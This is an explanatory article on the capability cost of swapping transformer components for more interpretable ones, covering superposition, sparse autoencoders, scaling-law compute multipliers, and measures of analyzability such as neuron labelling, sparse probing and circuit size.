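# What It Costs to Replace Transformer Components with More Analyzable Ones

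## The parts of a transformer and why they are hard to analyze

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The people who train such a model can inspect every number in it but still can't explain in much detail how it arrives at an answer. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to reverse engineer trained networks, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program.

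Transformers are hard to analyze partly because engineers chose their components for stable training and speed, not for ease of analysis. Some researchers have therefore built transformers that replace one component with another that should be easier to analyze. A component is analyzable if a person or a tool can work out what it computes and check the answer by experiment. The capability cost of a replacement is how much worse the changed model is than a standard one with the same resources. To understand why researchers would accept that loss, one has to know what each standard component does and how it hinders analysis.

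### One token's path through the model

GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, is weak by current standards but remains a common test subject, and its sizes are easy to keep in mind. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Twelve blocks follow. Each contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward layer), which works on each position separately:

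$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

LN is a normalization step. After the last block, the model applies one more normalization, and then an unembedding matrix converts the 768 numbers into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Training reduces the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

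The residual stream is relatively easy to analyze because, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) pointed out, it does no processing of its own. Its value at any point is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. One can therefore multiply the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a later one to measure how strongly the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote, even with many layers in between. If a transformer contained only linear steps like these, one could multiply the whole thing out, but the nonlinear steps in its other parts prevent this.

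### Normalization

Every layer reads the residual stream through a normalization step, which keeps the sizes of the numbers under control during training. In GPT-2 that step is LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta, \qquad \mu=\frac{x_1+\dots+x_H}{H}, \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{(x_1-\mu)^2+\dots+(x_H-\mu)^2}{H}+\epsilon}$$

Here $H$ is the length of the vector, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which drops the mean and usually $\beta$ as well:

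$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}x_h^2+\epsilon}}\odot\gamma$$

Most of LayerNorm is easy to analyze. Subtracting the mean, multiplying by $\gamma$ and adding $\beta$ are fixed operations that an analyst can fold into the neighbouring weight matrices. Dividing by $\sigma$ is harder to analyze because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, and so on everything that earlier components have written. As a result, the normalized output is not a sum of independent contributions. For example, if one component in a two-dimensional model with RMSNorm writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4), the root mean square of their sum, (3, 4), is about 3.54, so normalization turns the 3 into 0.85. If the second component had written nothing, the 3 would have become 1.41. In a real model, almost every component affects almost every later one in this way.

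The usual workaround is to record $\sigma$ on a given input and treat it as a constant. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error this causes in GPT-2 Small. They computed each attention head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token, once with $\sigma$ frozen, an approximation called direct logit attribution, and once exactly, by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and normalizing again. Over 1,000 text sequences, the average error was 49 percent of the average true effect, with a 95 percent interval of 30 to 66 percent. Even the lower end is a large error for a method that people use to decide which heads matter.

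### Attention

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, 12 of them in GPT-2 Small. Each head multiplies the normalized vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, all of a short length $d_k$. The match between position $i$ and a position $j$ at or before it is the score $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the head adds up the values in those proportions and sends the sum through an output matrix $W_O$:

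$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(s_{im})}, \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = W_O\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}v_j$$

If the attention weights are held fixed, the rest of the head is linear and fairly easy to analyze. The softmax is harder because an exponential is never zero, so every available token gets some weight, and small weights add up. Suppose one token out of 1,000 is relevant and scores 5 points above each of the others. Its weight is $e^5/(e^5+999)$, about 13 percent, and the 999 irrelevant tokens share the other 87 percent. The gap would have to reach 11.5 points for the relevant token to get 99 percent. An analyst therefore has to check that the irrelevant tokens' combined contribution is small before ignoring them.

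The weights must also sum to one, even when a head has no useful information to retrieve. The weight then concentrates on an uninformative token, usually the first in the text, called an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Meta's LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98 percent of heads. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) uses a small experiment to trace these sinks to the softmax formula. On a task that requires action only at one trigger position, a one-layer softmax model put nearly all its weight on the first token at every other position. The same model with ReLU (a function that returns zero for any negative input) in place of softmax did about as well, with almost no weight on that token.

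A large attention weight does not necessarily mean that a token matters. According to *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026), the sink token varies so little that it has hardly any influence on other features. A plot of a head's attention weights can therefore mostly show unused weight placed on the sink token.

### The MLP and its activation function

The MLP takes the normalized vector at one position, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a nonlinear activation function $\phi$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the width of the residual stream:

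$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}x+b_{\text{in}})+b_{\text{out}}$$

The numbers in the middle are the neurons. There are typically four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions, so 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 Small. Two common choices of activation function are

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z)\approx z\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7z)$$

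where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The two curves look much alike, but a ReLU neuron with a negative input contributes exactly nothing, and an analyst can cross it off for that token. A GELU neuron is almost never at zero: GELU(−1) is about −0.16 and GELU(−3) about −0.004. GPT-2 uses GELU, so practically all of its 36,864 neurons take part in every prediction, however faintly.

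The MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so an analysis that omits them leaves much of the model unexplained. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their 2021 analysis. They could expand small attention-only models into a sum of separate paths from input token to output score, but the GELU nonlinearity in an MLP prevents the same expansion. To understand an MLP, one has to find out what its neurons represent.

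### Dense weights and circuits

The number of connections also makes transformers hard to analyze. Each neuron in GPT-2 Small has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights, for a total of 4.7 million per MLP layer, and practically none of them is zero. Interpretability researchers hope to find circuits within the model. A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark.

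Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, give the idea an exact form. Their nodes are individual neurons, individual channels inside attention heads, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream. Their edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. To find the circuit for a task, they freeze nodes at their average values and look for the smallest set of live nodes with which the model still does the task. In an ordinary dense model nearly every possible edge exists, so even a few dozen nodes come with a thicket of connections, and nothing discourages training from spreading one computation thinly over many neurons. (Their own remedy is to force most weights to zero during training.)

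### Features, neurons and superposition

Neurons would be easier to analyze if each one represented a single feature. A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents and uses, such as the text being in French or the current token being inside a list. Some neurons do match a single feature, but many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. They found polysemantic neurons to be especially common in language models.

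Single neurons may not be the right unit to analyze. Features seem to correspond to directions in activation space, and those directions need not line up with single neurons. In the residual stream, individual coordinates have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from it, and get a model with identical behaviour.

Inside the MLP, rotating the activations and then rotating them back can change the result, because the activation function acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The activation function therefore makes the neuron axes special, and they are called a *privileged basis*. This encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

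The leading explanation for why neurons often don't each represent a single feature is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn to do this when the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept only the two most important, but when they were sparse, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon.

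*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes through the case of three features in two dimensions, which is enough to show how superposition works. The three feature directions are 120 degrees apart: $w_1=(1,0)$, $w_2=(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, $w_3=(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The stored vector is the sum of the directions of the active features. The value read back for feature $i$ is the ReLU of the dot product of the stored vector with $w_i$.

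| Active features (each with value 1) | Stored vector | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the decoder recovers it perfectly, because the interference on the other two is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. When two are active, the decoder recovers both at half strength. When all three are active, their vectors cancel out, so no decoder could distinguish that input from an empty one. Both coordinates of the stored vector also mix features. The first increases with feature 1 and decreases with features 2 and 3, so anyone who studied it alone would find it polysemantic.

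Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how rarely the features are active. If each is active on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 3 inputs in 10,000, and the average squared error is about 0.00015. A model that gave features 1 and 2 a dimension each and always read feature 3 as zero would have an error of 0.01, about 66 times as large.

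Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though. If two features are stored at right angles, one per neuron, and then rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features even though the features still don't overlap. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained models comes from superposition. The pressure toward superposition should be greatest in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues (2021) calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the MLP layers so far contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of those neurons send their output through it.

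### Why removing superposition should cost something

If superposition lets a model of a given size represent more, removing it should make the model worse. In the toy models, penalizing the hidden activations was enough to remove superposition, but it raised the loss. Elhage and colleagues expected "a large performance cost" for real language models, because so much of what these models represent appears extremely rarely in text. They guessed that people as little known as themselves are mentioned in fewer than one in a million tokens.

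*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) provides evidence for this. Among its toy models of equal width, those with stronger superposition had lower loss, and four families of open language models also showed strong superposition. The second finding is weaker than it sounds because, as Shi and colleagues observe, the analysis treats every vocabulary token as one feature and covers only the output matrix, leaving out the layers where most of the computation happens.

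The toy-model paper also describes limits to this expectation. It holds for a fixed number of neurons, but the real constraint on training is the number of arithmetic operations. An architecture that ran only the neurons an input needs could have a separate neuron for every feature and stay within that constraint. Mixture-of-experts models do this partially, by running only a few blocks of neurons per token. And if training settles at the level of superposition that minimizes the loss, reducing superposition slightly should barely raise the loss.

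The argument also doesn't cover every obstacle. It is no reason to think that a trained model needs LayerNorm's division, or the small amount of attention that softmax gives to irrelevant tokens. These may be byproducts of how engineers get models to train, and removing them may do little harm to performance, but only experiments can show which parts a model needs.

### Changing the model or analyzing it afterwards

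Replacing components is one of two broad strategies. The other leaves the model as it is and applies post-hoc tools, which are methods that analyze an unmodified model after training. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, a second, much wider network that learns to re-express an activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Uh+b), \qquad \hat h = Dz+c, \qquad \text{minimize } \|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$$

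The penalty on $z$ keeps most of its entries at zero, and the columns of $D$ are the candidate features. Researchers can learn $D$ for any model whose activations they can record, without reducing the model's capabilities.

Building one public collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models used more than a fifth as much compute as training GPT-3, according to Shi and colleagues. Their survey also describes ways the learned features can fail. In one autoencoder, a unit that seemed to detect words beginning with S did not activate on the word "short" because a more specific unit activated instead.

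The explanations are also incomplete. When researchers approximated the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with 10 million learned features, 39 percent of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, still ran through unexplained error terms. Gao and colleagues conclude that circuits found with such tools may partly reflect the tools' own abstractions rather than the model's mechanism.

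Even with a perfect list of its features, a transformer would still be hard to analyze, because when features overlap, some of the apparent connections between them are by-products of the overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and consider them a central problem in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to describing its circuits in general.

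Replacing a component avoids the approximation because researchers study the model itself. But someone must choose the replacement before training ends, and the loss of capability affects everyone who later uses the model. The gain in interpretability can also be smaller than it appears. Softmax linear units, an activation function meant to discourage superposition, made more neurons interpretable but may have hidden other features more deeply.

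The strategies can also work together. Elhage and colleagues suggested in the toy-model paper that reducing superposition somewhat, without eliminating it, might make a model easier to decode afterwards. A replacement component would then only need to make the post-hoc tools work better, rather than make the model readable by itself.

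## How to measure what a replacement costs and what it gains

Deciding whether a replacement is worthwhile requires knowing how much capability the model loses and how much easier it becomes to analyze. The drop in capability is simpler to measure because researchers agree that a lower loss is better, though there are still many ways to understate or overstate it. Researchers have no agreed measure of how much easier a model has become to analyze.

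### Start from a well-tuned standard model

The capability cost is a difference between two models, so mistakes in training the standard model distort it as much as mistakes in training the changed one. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found such a mistake in research on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast for a 100-million-parameter model by changing only the learning rate in a recipe that many of those papers had used as their baseline. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no new optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage shrank to about 1.1. They didn't test changes of architecture, but the same mistake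 would hide the cost of a replacement, because a worse component can appear to match a standard model that falls short of what it could do.

The changed model needs tuning too. In the same study, the best weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights during training) was about 0.6 for one optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW, so shared settings favour whichever method they suit. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, kept settings fixed when they compared dozens of modifications, because they thought a useful change should work without special tuning. They made one exception, for the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. Trying 25 configurations reduced its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the standard model's 2.182. Fixed settings make sense for finding improvements that anyone can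 adopt without retuning. Equal tuning effort on both sides is fairer for replacements meant to help analysis, because the aim there is to find out how little performance they can give up.

The comparison should also be made only after training ends. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross late in training, as the learning rate fell, so a model with lower loss halfway through can finish with higher loss.

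The same model scores differently when trained with different random seeds. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a standard 1.2-billion-parameter model with three seeds, and its average score on 12 tasks had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. A replacement that scores 0.3 points lower in a single run may therefore be no worse than the original, or it may be worse by well over half a point. This is a particular problem for research on analyzable components. Unlike a claim of improvement, a claim that a replacement is harmless is easier to support when results are noisy, because a small experiment will rarely find a significant difference. It's better to report the largest loss consistent with the data.

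### What to hold equal

Two different architectures are never equal in every respect, so researchers must choose what to match: parameters, training tokens, arithmetic operations, training time or memory. Each choice makes some designs look better than they are. Narang and colleagues reported several of these quantities side by side for models that all trained on the same 34 billion tokens. Five of the models are enough to show the problem:

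| Model | Parameters (millions) | Operations (trillions) | Training steps per second | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 223 | 11.1 | 3.50 | 1.838 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 | 40.0 | 0.88 | 2.053 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 232 | 16.3 | 2.24 | 1.821 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,100 | 11.7 | 3.18 | 1.758 |
| Funnel Transformer | 223 | 1.9 | 4.30 | 1.918 |

The mixture of softmaxes, which averages several output distributions, appears slightly better than the standard transformer when both are trained on the same number of tokens, but it needs 47 percent more operations. In the time the mixture took to train, the standard model could have been trained on 56 percent more text, which might well have eliminated the difference.

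Comparing models with equal parameter counts favours those that use each parameter many times. The Universal Transformer has little more than a third of the standard model's parameters, so it would look good against a standard model shrunk to the same parameter count. However, it does 3.6 times as many operations as the full-sized standard model and trains at a quarter of the speed.

Matching models by number of operations has the opposite bias. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model that runs only one of each layer's MLPs on each token, has the lowest loss in the table with almost the same number of operations, but it has five times as many parameters, and all of them must be kept in memory.

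The number of operations is also an imperfect guide to training time. The Funnel Transformer, which shortens the sequence as it passes through the layers, does about a sixth of the standard model's operations but trains only 23 percent faster. Training time also depends on how well programmers have optimized the code, which puts any new component at a disadvantage. One modification in the same study should in principle have added few operations, but it ran at 0.25 steps per second because of an inefficient implementation.

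Memory can rule out a design. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) wanted every MLP to receive its input as a few active features from a very large dictionary. With an ordinary learned dictionary in each layer, one version of their 1.3-billion-parameter model grew to 14.2 billion parameters and didn't fit on their hardware. They avoided this by computing the dictionary's directions when needed instead of storing them.

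For most purposes, the best choice is a compute-matched comparison that also reports training time and memory. Schug (2026) gives a good example in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*. Schug set four compute budgets between $10^{17}$ and $6\times10^{18}$ operations, trained models of several sizes at each, and chose the number of training tokens so that every run used exactly its budget. One can then compare the best model of each type. Architectures differ in their best size, so comparing them at a single size may strongly favor one. The matched models still differ greatly in memory, because Schug's largest models use less than 0.1 percent of their MLP parameters on any token.

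### Loss and tasks

Loss is a precise measure because every token in the test text contributes to it, but a replacement can harm performance on the tasks people use models for more than its loss suggests. Narang and colleagues found that a model's rank by perplexity predicted its rank on a set of language-understanding tests quite well (a correlation of 0.87), but predicted its rank on answering factual questions from memory less well (0.69).

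The gap can be much larger for some architectures. In Tay, Dehghani and colleagues' *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), a Funnel Transformer with 2.9 billion parameters reached a loss of 1.61, the same as a standard transformer with 738 million. But on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the Funnel model scored 68.0 and the standard one 78.3.

Zhao and colleagues found an even larger gap when they replaced the softmax in attention with a sigmoid, which maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1. The loss was only 2.4 percent above the standard model's, but the average task score fell from 48.3 to 32.2 percent, roughly what guessing would give on this mix of mostly multiple-choice tests. Anyone who looked only at the loss would have missed this drop. It may be partly due to their implementation, which divides every attention weight by the length of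 the text. That length was always 1,024 tokens in training but is often much shorter in a test question.

An average over many tasks is a better check than a single task, because single-task scores are too noisy. When the same researchers retrained their standard model on a different type of chip, the 12-task average changed by 0.01 points, while the score on one yes-or-no reading test changed by 2.9 points.

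### Converting a loss gap into compute

Loss gaps are hard to interpret on their own. A changed model with 8 percent higher loss usually needs several times as much compute to match the original, not 8 percent more. Converting a loss gap into compute accurately requires knowing how quickly loss falls as compute grows.

The usual starting point is a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced in 2022 along with a model named Chinchilla. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens,

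$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fit was wrong, mainly because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. They recovered 240 data points from a published plot and estimated $E=1.8172$, $\alpha=0.3478$ and $\beta=0.3658$.

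Training takes about $C=6ND$ operations. If $C$ is fixed, a larger model means less data, and setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the best balance is where $\alpha A/N^{\alpha}=\beta B/D^{\beta}$. It follows that the best $N$ grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and the best $D$ as $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$. Both penalties then shrink at the same rate, so

$$L(C)=E+K\,C^{-\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\approx 0.178$$

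where $K$ is a constant. Suppose a standard model reaches loss $L$ with a certain amount of compute, and the changed model reaches only $L+\Delta$ with the same amount. If the changed model follows the same curve with a larger $K$, it needs $m$ times the compute to get down to $L$, where

$$m=\left(\frac{L+\Delta-E}{L-E}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

This $m$ is the compute multiplier, and it depends on the gap's size relative to the remaining distance to the floor. Because $1/\gamma$ is about 5.6, a small relative gap requires a much larger relative increase in compute. At a loss of 3.0, a gap of 0.03 nats increases the distance from 1.183 to 1.213, or 2.5 percent. Since $1.025^{5.6}$ is about 1.15, the changed model needs about 15 percent more compute. At a loss of 2.0, the same gap increases the distance from 0.183 to 0.213, or 16 percent, and the changed model needs about 2.35 times the compute.

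| Standard model's loss | Multiplier for a gap of 0.03 nats | Multiplier for a gap of 0.10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.15 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 | 1.27 | 2.2 |
| 2.2 | 1.53 | 3.7 |
| 2.0 | 2.35 | 11.6 |

By the same formula, a model at a loss of 2.0 has used about 35,000 times the compute of a model at 3.0. A gap that looks trivial in a small experiment would therefore take a great deal of compute to make up if it stayed the same size in a large model. At a loss of 2.5, the "8 percent higher loss" is a gap of 0.2 nats, and the multiplier is about 4.2.

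These numbers are only as accurate as the curve used to calculate them, and close to the floor they depend heavily on $E$. Besiroglu and colleagues give $E$ a standard error of 0.03, and moving it by that much in either direction would change the 2.35 to as little as 2.1 or as much as 2.7. With the original Chinchilla parameters, the figure would be 1.8.

The curve also depends on the training text and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts the text into tokens. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used a floor of 1.9 for its data and measured an exponent of 0.093. On that curve, closing a gap of 0.03 nats at a loss of 3.0 would take 34 percent more compute, not 15. The shape of the formula is also open to question. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, whose errors were about a third as large as the Chinchilla formula's when predicting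 bigger models in one collection of training runs. But the two formulas did about equally badly when extrapolating far beyond the data.

The safest method is for researchers to make their own curve rather than borrow one. They can train a standard model at several compute budgets, draw a curve through the resulting losses, and read off how much compute the standard model needs to match the changed model's loss. This needs no assumption about the floor, as long as the changed model's loss lies within the range of the curve.

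Run-to-run differences also look larger when converted to compute. The two copies of Zhao and colleagues' standard model, trained on different chips, differed in loss by 0.015 nats. At their loss of about 2.5, that difference is equivalent to 13 percent more compute on the refitted Chinchilla curve. Supporting a claim that a replacement needs 5 percent more compute therefore takes many repeated runs.

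At 1.3 billion parameters, the model that Mack and colleagues built needed 20 billion training tokens to reach about the same loss as a standard model trained on 3 billion. That is 6.7 times as many tokens, and each token took 1.22 times as long, so training took about 8 times as long overall. At 205 million parameters, it needed 9.4 times as many tokens and each took 1.47 times as long, for about 14 times the training time. Reporting only the time per token would have left out most of the increase.

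Even a multiplier of 8 is probably too low, because the standard model in this comparison was trained on only 2.3 tokens per parameter, while the best ratio is about 20 according to Besiroglu and colleagues' fit. By that fit, a smaller standard model trained on more text would have reached the same loss with roughly 60 percent of the compute, which would raise the multiplier to about 13.

### Constant and growing costs

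Most experiments on replacements use small models, so a reader needs to know whether the replacements would harm a large model as much. A replacement can make a model worse by raising $E$, raising $K$ or lowering $\gamma$ in the curve $L=E+KC^{-\gamma}$.

If the replacement only increases $K$, the compute multiplier is the same at every scale, and the gap in nats shrinks as the models improve. If it lowers the exponent from $\gamma$ to $\gamma'$, the multiplier grows in proportion to $C^{\gamma/\gamma'-1}$. For example, a drop from 0.178 to 0.160 would more than double the multiplier for every thousandfold increase in compute. If it raises the floor $E$, the changed model can never reach some losses, however much compute it gets. A "fixed cost" could therefore mean a fixed multiplier, which is good news, or a fixed gap in nats, which means that the multiplier keeps growing.

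Gundlach and colleagues treat the multiplier as a function of compute for this reason, and they found examples of both patterns. They took a modern transformer and undid four changes that engineers had made since 2017, to the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The older version was less efficient, but its loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate, so the multiplier was roughly constant. For the LSTM, the type of network that transformers displaced, the multiplier grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times the transformer's compute to reach a lower one.

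This is mildly encouraging for replacements, since researchers want to replace both the activation function and normalization. But all of these models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and going back to an older activation function isn't the same as adopting one designed for analysis.

Researchers need compute-matched comparisons at several widely spaced budgets to tell whether the multiplier is constant or grows with compute. Schug's four budgets span a factor of 60. Over that range, a drop in the exponent from 0.178 to 0.170 would raise the multiplier by only about 20 percent. At a loss of 3.0, that is 0.04 nats, not much more than the difference between two runs of the same model. A wider range makes such a drop easier to see. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) covers three orders of magnitude in its sweeps and reports a small,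 fixed offset for its concept layers.

### Architecture changes often fail to transfer

There is good reason to distrust results from a single laboratory at a single model size. When Narang and colleagues reimplemented dozens of published modifications in one codebase, most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly small changes, such as a different activation function or RMSNorm in place of LayerNorm, or designs that used more parameters or more time. Several other helpful modifications had been developed in the same codebase the researchers used, which suggests that a modification's success can depend on details of the surrounding software. Mistakes in the reimplementation are a less likely explanation for the failures, because the researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who answered confirmed that it was correct.

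Tay and colleagues then trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters, and found that the best architecture changed with scale. The Evolved Transformer, which was found by automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the standard transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher one at the largest (1.55 against 1.49). The Performer, which approximates attention to reduce computation on long texts, was worse from the start and fell further behind. Between 224 and 739 million parameters, its loss fell from 2.23 to 2.16, while the standard transformer's fell from 1.75 to 1.61. The standard transformer improved faster with scale than the other nine architectures.

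Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 19 newer modifications at 1.2 billion parameters. Six beat the standard model by more than two standard deviations. But with 19 comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 percent threshold is about 62 percent, and only two of the six remained significant after a correction for this. One of those two, a rearrangement of the normalization layers, broke down during training in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters, at nearly the same point each time.

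The direction of the effects was more consistent. Seven modifications that had scored above the standard model at 1.2 billion parameters, some only slightly, also finished training at 3 billion, and all seven still scored higher. Their order changed a lot, and the previous leader fell to sixth. This is weaker evidence than seven independent comparisons would be, because all seven used the same single run of the standard model, and an unlucky run would have put them all ahead.

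Testing a replacement in a model with around a billion parameters is probably a decent way to tell whether it helps or hurts. The test isn't reliable for choosing the best of several similar replacements, and it can't rule out that training will become unstable in a larger model.

### Labelling neurons

The most direct way to measure analyzability is to check whether people can say what each neuron does. Researchers usually collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask a person or a language model to describe what those inputs have in common. They then rate how well the description fits, and the score is the share of neurons with good descriptions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues relied on human ratings of this kind for softmax linear units, but later work has cast doubt on these ratings.

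Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations can be misleading. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. For many neurons, the sentences that activated the neuron most strongly shared an obvious pattern within one dataset but a different pattern in another, so anyone who had used only one dataset would have been confident in a wrong description. For example, one neuron's top sentences were related to song titles in one dataset but not in a set of sentences from Wikipedia.

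*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) suggests that using a neuron's strongest activations as examples helped cause this illusion, because they measure recall (the share of the neuron's activations that the description covers) but not precision (the share of inputs matching the description that activate the neuron). *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that these examples also leave out the neuron's weaker activations.

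A description based on a neuron's strongest activations can miss most of its activity. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens, and its 20 strongest activations are all on French words. A rater who saw only those 20 would call it a French neuron and give that description the top score. But suppose the text contains 5,000 French tokens, and the neuron is active on just 150 of them. The neuron would then be a poor French detector, because it responds to 3 percent of French tokens, and the description would cover 15 percent of the tokens that activate it.

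Judging neurons by their top examples is a serious problem when comparing architectures. A new activation function can change how activity divides between strong and weak values, making the top examples look cleaner while the neuron as a whole stays as polysemantic as before. *Beyond Top Activations* recommends measuring the correlation between description and activation over all inputs. That is a clear improvement, but a full assessment should also consider how much the weak activations affect the model's output. Leaving them unexplained matters less if their combined effect is negligible.

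Automated labelling, in which a language model writes and tests the descriptions, lets researchers check many more neurons, but high scores are easy to get. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The ordinary versions scored 0.90 for interpretability and the constrained ones 0.87. Without that comparison, 0.87 would look impressive, so a study of a replacement should include a similar control.

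### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a known property of the text, such as whether it is in French, from a model's activations. A sparse probe uses only a few neurons or features, sometimes just one. If it still predicts the property accurately, the property seems to have its own neuron or small group of neurons instead of being spread over the whole layer.

Unlike ratings of top examples, probing tests all kinds of inputs, including those that should not activate the neuron. But researchers can only probe for properties they have thought of and labelled, and the model's own features may be quite different. As Madsen and colleagues note, a successful probe also shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

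A chance match is also more likely among a million features than among 3,000 neurons, so researchers should pick the features on one set of examples and measure accuracy on another. Controls matter here too, since Korznikov and colleagues' random autoencoders scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for the trained ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that probes built on sparse autoencoders at first seemed to have an advantage in some settings, but that better ordinary probes matched them.

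Sparse probing and automated labelling can even rank the same two sets of features in opposite orders. Mack and colleagues compared the features built into their model with those that a common type of sparse autoencoder found in a standard model. The built-in features scored slightly higher on sparse probing (0.802 against 0.786) but lower on automated labelling (0.796 against 0.859).

### The size of a circuit

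Circuit size is a natural measure if the aim is to understand how a model carries out a task. To measure it, researchers prune the model to the smallest part that still does the task well enough and count the connections that remain. Gao and colleagues did this and found that circuits were about 16 times smaller in their models with mostly zero weights.

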